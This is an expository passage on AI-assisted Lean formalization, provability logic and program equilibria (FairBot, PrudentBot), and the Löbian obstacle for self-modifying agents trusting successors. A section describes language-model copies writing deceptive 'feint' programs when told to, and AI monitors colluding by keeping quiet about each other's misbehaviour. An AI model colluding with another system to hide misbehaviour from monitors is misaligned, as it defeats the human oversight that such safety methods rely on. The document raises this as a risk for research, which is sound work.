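AI systems have also translated long human proofs into Lean. For this task they are given a published proof as well as a statement, and the difficulty is in filling in every detail. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a team of agents that formalized the theorem in just under two weeks, closely following Andrew Wiles's original proof. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A comparison tool confirmed that their theorem matched the one already stated in Mathlib. The result was 13 million lines long, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

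Formalization can also improve the mathematics. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), Lu, Deng and colleagues supervised agents that wrote 126,367 lines of Lean over 63 days to formalize a central step in a famous result about quantum computation. The project corrected some conditions and error bounds in the published proof and strengthened the main theorem.

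Resolution, an AI safety startup, has used the same approach for alignment research. It formalized Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities. A singularity is a point where a shape defined by polynomial equations isn't smooth, such as the crossing point of a figure eight. Hironaka proved that, over the real and complex numbers among others, one can always construct a smooth shape that projects onto the original and matches it away from the singularities. For the figure eight, this is like lifting one strand above the other so that they no longer meet, while their shadow on the ground is still an eight.

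The theorem is useful in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The settings that fit the data best can form a shape with singularities, and the geometry near the singularities affects how the model learns. Resolution hopes to use this connection to understand how networks generalize from their training data, and eventually to shape what they learn.

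According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*, a researcher first worked with agents on a short plan that people could follow and a detailed 112-page plan that broke the existing proofs into small steps. An "orchestrator" agent then assigned the steps to other agents, which worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the project stayed on course. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in tokens and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean.

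Resolution has already used the resulting library to extend parts of singular learning theory. The agents had unusually good source material, because mathematicians have accepted Hironaka's theorem for sixty years and have published several proofs of it. Resolution will still have to study neural networks to find out whether the geometry of singularities will help anyone control what they learn.

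## Modal agents: questions a program can decide

Modal agents are game-playing programs that choose a move by checking a formula of provability logic about their opponent. Since 2014 an ordinary computer program has been able to settle contests between them, so this part of agent foundations hasn't needed AI provers. The method is simple enough to carry out by hand. It doesn't work for questions that involve all possible opponents, chance or limited computing time, but some of those questions are well suited to an AI prover.

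### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting then earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. They play only once, so they can't punish each other for defecting as they could in a repeated game.

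The problem changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they move. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that researchers now call CliqueBot. It cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 points each. A player who submitted a different program would get at most 1 point, because CliqueBot would defect against it. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of pair a "program equilibrium", meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

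CliqueBot is brittle, though. If one player adds a comment to the code, the two programs no longer match and both defect. If each program instead runs the other's code to see what it does, they may never stop.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that prove things about each other's behaviour. They write X(Y) = C for "X cooperates with Y" and X(Y) = D for "X defects against Y". Their simplest example, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, is FairBot:

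FairBot(X) = C if PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C]. Otherwise FairBot(X) = D.

If PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. It is less obvious what two FairBots do against each other, but they cooperate. One might expect both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

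To see why, let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By definition, FairBot cooperates with itself if PA proves φ, and PA can prove this from FairBot's code. So PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ φ. Both copies of FairBot find the proof and cooperate.

The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves □A → B and □B → A, and therefore □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), so by Löb's theorem it proves A ∧ B. FairBots written in different programming languages therefore cooperate, as do some that use incompatible formal systems, such as a FairBot that assumes PA is consistent and one that assumes it isn't.

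FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 points when it could safely have taken 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates with X only if both of these hold:

- PA ⊢ [X(PrudentBot) = C]
- PA+1 ⊢ [X(DefectBot) = D]

DefectBot always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it and provably defect against at least one program.

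Some people would call FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot a virtue. Barasz and colleagues respond with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and spread it. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so formally the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus is playing CooperateBot. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to infect their friends in return. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that choosing between FairBot and PrudentBot depends partly on which opponents deserve consideration, which no theorem about the two programs settles.

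### The logic GL

To work out these contests, one can ignore nearly everything about arithmetic except provability. The logic that remains is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters standing for sentences, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the symbol □. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives these axioms and rules:

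- Every formula that is true by the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone is an axiom.
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B) is an axiom.
- □(□A → A) → □A is an axiom.
- From A and A → B, infer B.
- From A, infer □A.

The axiom □(□A → A) → □A is Löb's theorem written as a formula, so the theorem has a short proof in GL. Suppose GL proves □A → A. Putting a box in front gives □(□A → A), and the axiom then gives □A. Combining this with □A → A gives A.

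That proof is short because the axiom contains most of the content. Somebody still had to show that PA obeys it, and the argument for Löb's theorem in PA uses a self-referential sentence. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, introduce it through the trick sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. PA can't express "true" for its own sentences, but it can express "provable". So for any sentence A, Gödel's methods produce a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to "if B is provable, then A". Now suppose that PA ⊢ □A → A. Then PA also proves each of these:

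1. B ↔ (□B → A), by the choice of B.
2. □B → (□□B → □A), by applying the rules for □ to line 1.
3. □B → □□B, because PA can check that a proof is a proof.
4. □B → □A, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □B → A, from line 4 and the assumption that □A → A.
6. B, from lines 1 and 5.
7. □B, because line 6 is now a theorem.
8. A, from lines 5 and 7.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL captures exactly which general principles about provability PA can prove. A formula of GL becomes a sentence of arithmetic when its letters are replaced with arithmetic sentences and □ is read as PA's own formula for "provable in PA". GL proves the formula if and only if PA proves every sentence that can be produced this way. No algorithm can decide whether PA proves an arbitrary sentence, but there is one for GL, so a program can decide which of these general principles PA proves.

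Another theorem ensures that a contest between modal agents has a definite outcome. The programs' definitions are circular, because what FairBot does depends on what its opponent does and vice versa. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that this kind of circularity can always be removed in GL. If the letter p appears in a formula A(p) only inside boxes, then A(p) has a "fixed point", a formula B without p such that GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. For example, a sentence that means "I am not provable" satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. Its fixed point is ¬□⊥, so the sentence is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. When FairBot plays itself, p ↔ □p holds and the fixed point is ⊤, so mutual cooperation is the only solution, even though mutual defection may look just as consistent.

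### Working out a contest world by world

A program can find the outcome without computing the fixed point by evaluating each formula at a series of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within each world, and □P holds at a world if and only if P holds at every lower-numbered world.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every formula of the form □P holds there, including □⊥, as if PA were inconsistent and could prove anything. At every higher world □⊥ is false, because ⊥ fails at world 0. The values may change over the first few worlds before they settle, and if PA proves only truths, the settled values match what the programs actually do.

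The contests below need these formulas, in which each letter means that the program named cooperates with the opponent named:

- FairBot against itself: p ↔ □p.
- FairBot against DefectBot: r ↔ □⊥, because DefectBot's cooperation is simply false.
- FairBot against PrudentBot: q ↔ □s.
- PrudentBot against FairBot: s ↔ □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r).
- PrudentBot against CooperateBot: t ↔ □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤).

The phrase "¬□⊥ →" means "if PA is consistent, then". It turns PrudentBot's search for a proof in PA+1 into a search for a proof in PA.

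| Move | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Settles at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot against itself | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |

The last row takes the most work. At world 0 every boxed formula holds, so PrudentBot cooperates. It also cooperates at world 1, because the sentence "if PA is consistent, then CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" holds at world 0, where PA counts as inconsistent. At world 2 the sentence must also hold at world 1, but there PA counts as consistent and CooperateBot still cooperates with DefectBot. The sentence fails, so PrudentBot defects. It defects at every later world too, because each one also requires the sentence to hold at world 1.

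The evaluation can stop once no boxed formula changes between one world and the next, because nothing will change afterwards. Each boxed formula can change only once as the worlds go up, from true to false, so a contest whose formulas contain ten boxes settles by world 10 at the latest. Checking only the moves is not enough, because PrudentBot makes the same move against CooperateBot at worlds 0 and 1 and then switches.

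The table also shows what each formal system can prove. PA proves that a program makes a certain move if the program makes it at every world, while PA+1 proves this if the program makes the move at every world from world 1 on. So PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which would amount to proving its own consistency, but PA+1 can. PrudentBot therefore needs PA+1 for its second condition. If it looked for both proofs in PA, it would never find a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot. It would defect against its own copies for the same reason.

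Deciding an arbitrary formula of GL is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input. The known methods can take exponential time. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, notes that the problem is already this hard for formulas with one free letter, but that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for formulas with none. A contest between two given modal agents falls into the polynomial-time case because the agents' definitions determine every letter.

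Two of the 2014 paper's authors, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that computes the outcomes of these contests, and the team used it to check their results. *A primer on provability logic*, a tutorial on the forum where much of this work appears, reports that the program was fast enough to verify the paper's examples, so an AI prover would have had nothing to add.

### Theorems about modal agents in general

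Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent X by a formula whose letters all appear inside boxes. The formula may mention whether the opponent cooperates with X and with certain simpler modal agents. If it mentions none of these simpler agents, X has rank 0. FairBot has rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula refers to DefectBot.

They prove that no opponent can exploit PrudentBot, again assuming that PA is sound, and that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. They also prove that modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that two opponents act alike against every program, a modal agent makes the same move against both. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, since it cooperates with exact copies of itself but defects against rewritten copies that behave the same way.

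Another theorem explains why PrudentBot's action has to depend on how its opponent treats DefectBot. Any rank-0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also provably cooperates with CooperateBot. A rank-0 agent's action depends only on what PA proves about how the opponent treats that agent. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it can also prove that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates back. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with the agent, so the agent's formula gives the same result for both opponents.

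These theorems cover infinitely many agents, so no finite number of contests could have proved them. People had to find the proofs themselves, as they did for the result that no agent does best against every opponent.

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein began checking this kind of reasoning by machine in 2016, using Agda, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They proved versions of Löb's theorem for several small formal languages. The shortest takes 12 lines, but it adds the theorem to the language as a rule, so it shows only that the rule is safe to add. A longer version derives the theorem from the assumption that the language contains self-referential sentences.

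Gross and colleagues then defined DefectBot, CooperateBot and FairBot. In their version, each program outputs a statement that is true if and only if it cooperates. This is enough to prove theorems but doesn't produce a program that can play. They also had trouble combining generality with a simple proof. Their main framework has a general definition of "bot", but in it they leave FairBot's cooperation with itself as an exercise for the reader. They prove it simply in an appendix, using a different framework with no general definition of a bot. People formalizing the field today face similar choices, and using an AI prover doesn't remove them if the user wants a reusable theory as well as a theorem.

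### Where the decision procedure stops

GL can't express "for every agent". Barasz and colleagues imagine a program that cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates and that no program can exploit it. The second condition refers to all programs, so this program isn't a modal agent. They list finding a good way to study such programs as an open problem.

Adding quantifiers to the logic helps express such conditions but removes the decision procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, GL becomes undecidable if its formulas can quantify over sentences. If they can quantify over numbers, no algorithm can even list all the formulas that are valid for PA. A prover can still prove particular theorems about all agents, as people did in 2014, but it has no procedure that guarantees an answer.

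#### Programs that use chance

GL also has no probabilities. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers a program called ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other until one happens to cooperate at random. This keeps the simulation from running forever, and the copying then makes both programs cooperate.

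It also makes defection more tempting, because a player who always defects against this program gets 4 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. That average is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3.

Oesterheld asked whether programs that cooperate for such different reasons also cooperate with each other, and proved that FairBot and the ε-grounded program do. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent does, and the ε-grounded program cooperates whenever FairBot does. PA can verify both facts, so it proves that if the ε-grounded program provably cooperates, then it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too. Oesterheld proves the same for a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too".

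PrudentBot needs a small change because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot. The modified PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with the ε-grounded program if θ is at most 1 − ε and defects if θ is higher.

Oesterheld handles chance in PA by giving each random program an infinite string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when its first three bits are all 0. Once the string is fixed, the program is deterministic, and the proofs only have to distinguish strings that start with 000 from those that don't. These proofs are easy, but Oesterheld had to find them one pair at a time because the world-by-world method doesn't cover random programs.

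#### Limits on the length of proofs

The most important practical limit is time. FairBot, as defined above, searches through infinitely many proofs, so it isn't a program anyone could run. The obvious replacement, FairBot_k, considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but it might be longer than k characters.

Critch proved a version of the theorem that accounts for length. Write □ₙA for "A has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement that depends on a number k. Suppose that for some sufficiently fast-growing function f, the formal system proves that

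□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for every k.

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. How fast f has to grow depends on how many characters the system needs to prove that a given proof exists. Critch expects this number to be roughly proportional to the length of the given proof in a well-designed system. If so, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". By definition, a proof of p(k) with at most k characters makes FairBot_k cooperate, so the condition holds with f(k) = k. Two copies of FairBot_k therefore cooperate once k is large enough. Critch extends this to many pairs of different programs, as long as each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and searches through somewhat longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

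The theorem doesn't specify how large k has to be. If the threshold were 10¹⁰⁰, no physical computer could reach it. Levine poses a general form of this question as an open problem, asking how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be if the premise has a proof of k symbols. He asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system, and adds that someone still has to verify one of the conditions of Critch's theorem for a specific system. Levine's question is close to ideal for an AI prover because, once someone chooses the formal system, the statement is exact, a proof assistant can check the answer, and the answer would indicate whether FairBot_k could ever be practical.

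Provers are already being used on related questions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues formalized contests between programs with limited proof searches in Lean, which they believe nobody had done before (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). Levine adds that the team has an automated pipeline that writes proofs that pairs of programs cooperate.

They also settled an open contest between DupocBot and CupodBot. DupocBot is another name for FairBot_k, and stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Without limits on proof length, the world-by-world method gives the result at once. DupocBot cooperates at world 0 and defects from world 1 on, while CupodBot does the reverse, so DupocBot wins by 4 points to 0. That calculation no longer applies when proof length is limited.

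Duclaux and colleagues solved the limited version with a "transposition argument", which uses the fact that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. Suppose both programs have the same limit k and DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the words throughout that proof gives an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. But DupocBot cooperates, because it found its proof, so the formal system has proved something false. If the system proves only truths, DupocBot therefore finds no proof and defects. CupodBot finds no proof for the same reason, and cooperates. The result matches the unlimited case, but reaching it took a new idea, and the argument works only in a formal system where the swap leaves proof length unchanged.

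The outcomes of some other contests depend on unanswered questions about how long certain proofs have to be. For these contests, Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean how the outcome depends on the answer. This is a sensible way to use a proof assistant on a question still out of reach, because it shows the next prover exactly which fact is missing.

### Ideal proof-searchers and real agents

Modal agents do very well on the checklist above. The statements are exact, machines can check the answers, and FairBot against itself is a test case that nearly everyone got wrong. Different definitions also agree somewhat, since proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other, and cooperation survives limits on proof length. But this is weaker evidence than the agreement between definitions of computability, because people designed all of these programs to cooperate in the Prisoner's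 Dilemma.

The theorems refute the claim that cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma always requires identical players or a willingness to risk exploitation. One counterexample is enough for that, even if it is as unrealistic as FairBot. It is much harder to use the theorems to predict what real systems will do. Barasz and colleagues say that their setup is artificial, because the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations. They present their theorems as evidence that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

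Early attempts to put this into practice went poorly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. Analysing an opponent's program was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organizers of a later tournament gave the programs a safe built-in way to simulate their opponents instead.

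Language models make it much easier to read code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as "approximate interpreters" that read an opponent's program and judge what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this ability on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asking models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden and 84% with nearly every name in the code scrambled. Today's models are far stronger than o4-mini, so these scores are probably a lower bound on their accuracy.

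FairBot can't be exploited because it acts only on proofs, and PA proves nothing false if it is sound. But a model that judges code by reading it, even a very accurate one, can make mistakes, and an opponent can write code designed to cause them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other in ten successive matches. Before each match, a copy could read the program its opponent had used in the previous match. They told some copies to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Only the copies told to use deception used many feints, programs written mainly to mislead the opponent.

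The programs could also analyse their opponent's code during a match, but they did this mostly in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they moved toward simple strategies that respond to the opponent's earlier moves, such as copying its last one. Such strategies are reasonable in a ten-round match but impossible in the one-shot game, which FairBot was meant to address. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't use formal verification, and they leave open whether code written by language models can meet machine-checked safety requirements. So their experiments don't test whether real agents could cooperate the way FairBot does.

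Duclaux and colleagues instead relax the assumption that each program knows its opponent's code. A real system might be able to query another model without seeing its weights, or might know only that they both come from the same company. In the extended theory, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information about the opponent increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

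They treat that cooperation as a danger. Some safety methods have one AI system monitor another or argue against it in front of a human judge, and these methods fail if the two systems collude. In the resulting Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperate" means keeping quiet about the other system's misbehaviour and "defect" means reporting it. FairBot's theorem still holds, but a designer would want to prevent its conditions from being met, for instance by limiting what the two systems can learn about each other.

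## The Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor

Löb's theorem lets two copies of FairBot cooperate, but it also prevents an agent that acts on proofs from proving that acting on proofs is safe. This is a problem when the agent wants to hand its work to a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Their announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, introduces "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

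### How the obstacle arises

Suppose an agent runs a reactor, and its goal G is that the reactor never melts down. It reasons in a theory T that includes PA, and takes an action b only if T proves b → G. It is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. With □φ now meaning "T proves φ", the agent would like to argue as follows:

1. If the successor takes an action b, then □(b → G). The agent can prove this by reading the successor's code.
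2. If □(b → G), then b → G.
3. So G holds whatever the successor does.

The argument fails at step 2. T would have to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b the successor might take, and by Löb's theorem it can do so only for actions where it already proves b → G. The agent would therefore have to check every possible action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that is better at finding proofs.

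For example, suppose T proves that pulling out the control rods causes a meltdown. The successor would pull them out only if it found a proof in T that doing so was safe. That proof would contradict the first, so if T is consistent, the successor will never pull out the rods. But the agent can't use this argument to approve the successor, because a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA plus every sentence of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same sentences about T₁. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, and that successor can approve one that uses T₀, but the last can't approve any successor. Starting from T₁₀₀ allows more generations, but the chain still ends. Each generation also reasons in a weaker theory than the one before, although the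 goal was to build more capable successors.

### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed several ways around the obstacle. In the one known as parametric polymorphism, every generation uses the same theory, which includes a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. One version, T_κ, consists of PA and the following axiom for every formula φ:

If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

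The agent's goal is now that the reactor stays safe for the next κ steps. If the successor proves that its action keeps the reactor safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude that the reactor will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. Adding the current step gives κ steps, so the agent approves the successor. The successor can use the same argument, in the same theory, to approve its own successor.

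The new axioms are true for every value of κ, by induction. When κ is 0, they are vacuously true. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything T_κ proves is true when κ is n, which is what the new axioms state when κ is n + 1. This argument doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because it is made from outside T_κ and the agent can't give it within T_κ.

This method gives the agent a weaker conclusion. The agent proves only that the reactor stays safe for κ steps, where κ could be any number. Someone outside can infer that the reactor stays safe forever, but the agent can't. The method also works only for goals that a designer can express in terms of a limited number of steps.

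### An early attempt in a proof assistant

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares treated the problem more generally in a 2015 paper on Vingean reflection. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they wanted to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable, since machines that can improve themselves might far surpass human intelligence. Their paper includes a variant of parametric polymorphism called model polymorphism, which Fallenstein soon tried to implement.

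Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, used the proof assistant HOL4, whose language is higher-order logic (HOL), and started from a formal copy of HOL inside HOL. Kumar and others had already proved that whatever the inner copy proves is true in every model of its axioms, meaning every collection of objects that the axioms correctly describe. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a statement φ, builds a model in which the inner version of φ means the same as the outer one, and proves that the meanings match. It follows that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

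Outer HOL can't prove this without a further assumption, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a "strongly inaccessible cardinal" exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by collecting all the subsets of a set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't prove it. Inner HOL doesn't have the assumption, so trust again drops by one level. If outer HOL assumes n + 1 such cardinals, it can trust inner proofs that assume n of them.

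To explain how to stop the decline, they use the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If the replacement mechanism never changes, the designers only have to verify it once. The hard case is an update that may change the mechanism too.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it receives a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested cardinals implies Safe(t, v). Fallenstein and Kumar proved that if inner HOL has such a proof, then t + 1 nested cardinals do in fact imply Safe(t, v). Each replacement uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so every version can use the same rule. The designers still have to assume that t nested cardinals exist for every t, which follows from the stronger assumption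 that a Mahlo cardinal exists.

The theorem-producing program worked, but the operating system was only an example. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying, self-verifying system for later, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives toy models of agents in HOL as their next goal. It also reports that the implementation exposed difficulties that the theory hadn't revealed. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition, such as that of a list, apply to many types of object. The program separately handles each of the finitely many versions that a statement uses.

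Fallenstein and Kumar also discuss Milawa, a proof checker that can already replace itself. It accepts a new checker if it receives a proof that the old one could have proved everything the new one can. This doesn't require Milawa to prove its own soundness, because the new checker is no less trustworthy than the old one. The new checker might work faster, but it can't prove anything that the old one couldn't prove in principle.

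### Changing the logic

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) looks for a way around the obstacle in the logics that philosophers and economists use to model knowledge and belief. Write Bφ for "the agent believes φ" and Kφ for "the agent knows φ". The proof of Löb's theorem carries over from provability to belief if the language contains self-referential sentences and B obeys the same rules as □. These rules require the agent to draw conclusions from its beliefs, believe every theorem of the logic, and believe that it believes φ whenever it believes φ ("positive introspection").

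Standard logics also require beliefs to be consistent or knowledge to be true. Ahrenbach shows that four well-known logics become inconsistent as a result, and proposes two replacements that drop positive introspection. In one, an agent that believes φ must not believe that it doesn't know φ; in the other, it must not *know* that it doesn't know φ.

An agent that acts on proofs can't easily use this escape. For such an agent, believing φ means having a proof of φ. PA can verify any such proof, so positive introspection holds whether or not the designer wants it.

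The replacements also have trouble with knowledge. Both keep the axiom Kφ → φ and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Ahrenbach thinks a logic for humanlike agents should include sentences like S, which means "the agent doesn't know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know S. But that is what S means, so S is a theorem, and by the rule the agent knows it. This contradiction is a form of the "knower paradox", which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, and it doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach shows with small models that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from the new axioms, but no such model can contain S, so the proposal prevents one derivation of a contradiction while still allowing this shorter one.

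In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver instead restricts the successor. Weaver adds to arithmetic a predicate for what an agent may assert, and lets the second agent think but not act, which makes it more like an adviser than a replacement. The first agent then has to endorse only the particular action that the second recommends, and doesn't need to vouch in advance for every judgement the second could make. In a self-rewriting machine, this might mean protecting some of the code from being rewritten.

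### Agents that don't act on proofs

All of these constructions concern agents that reason by formal proof, and real AI systems don't work that way. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. The point is stronger now that most AI agents run on language models. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that accepts high confidence instead of proof might never face the obstacle.

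One reply is that a long series of changes requires extremely high confidence in each one. If an agent rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that its goals survive is only about 37%. Proof is the best-known way to achieve lower error rates. This reply has less force for a system that people update a few times a year and can roll back. But even where Löb's theorem doesn't apply, a probabilistic agent still needs a reason to trust its successor's judgement. Several researchers have therefore looked for positive results about probabilistic trust.

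#### Probabilistic reflection

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz considered a probability function P that applies to every sentence in its language, including sentences about P. They required that if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". They proved that such a function exists.

To see how it avoids paradox, let L be the sentence "P(L) is less than ½". If P(L) were 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to "P(L) is less than ½", which is L itself, so P(L) would have to be 1. If P(L) were 0.7, P would assign probability 1 to L being false, so P(L) would have to be 0. The only consistent value is ½. P then assigns probability 1 to P(L) being between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower range around ½, but assigns only probability ½ to P(L) being below ½.

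So P cannot describe its own values with perfect precision, which is a small loss. A bigger drawback, as Demski and colleagues note, is that no feasible computation produces such a function. The function's existence also doesn't settle when an agent should approve a successor.

#### Logical inductors

Logical inductors are computable, and they price mathematical sentences like shares. A share in φ pays 1 if the sentence φ is true and 0 if it is false. Its price on day n, written P_n(φ), lies between 0 and 1.

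The condition that no trader can make unlimited profit with limited losses can also be stated exactly. A trader is a program that runs in polynomial time and whose trades depend continuously on the prices. Its holdings on a given day have one value for each way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that is compatible with the theorems known so far. The condition is that no trader has values that grow without limit over time but never fall below some fixed amount.

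Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors come to trust their own future beliefs. Let φ_n be a sentence that the inductor considers on day n, and f(n) a later day. Roughly, they proved that

P_n(φ_n, given that P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p) is at least p, minus an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows.

For example, φ_n might be a claim about a digit of π that takes a year to calculate. Once the inductor has run for long enough, its current probability for the claim, conditional on its probability next year being above 90%, is at least about 90%. If its prices systematically broke this rule, a trader could profit by buying now and selling at a higher price next year. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of trust, because it doesn't require certainty that the inductor's future beliefs are right.

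The guarantee applies only in the long run, and it concerns an inductor's trust in itself. The question people face about AI is much closer to when one inductor should trust another. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for prospective students, describes a plan to study that question by modeling human scientific progress as one inductor and AI progress as another.

### Tiling theorems for expected utility

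An agent can trust its successor's beliefs and still want to change the successor's decisions. Demski and colleagues therefore say that an agent trusts a later decision if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to change how that decision is made. They study agents that use updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

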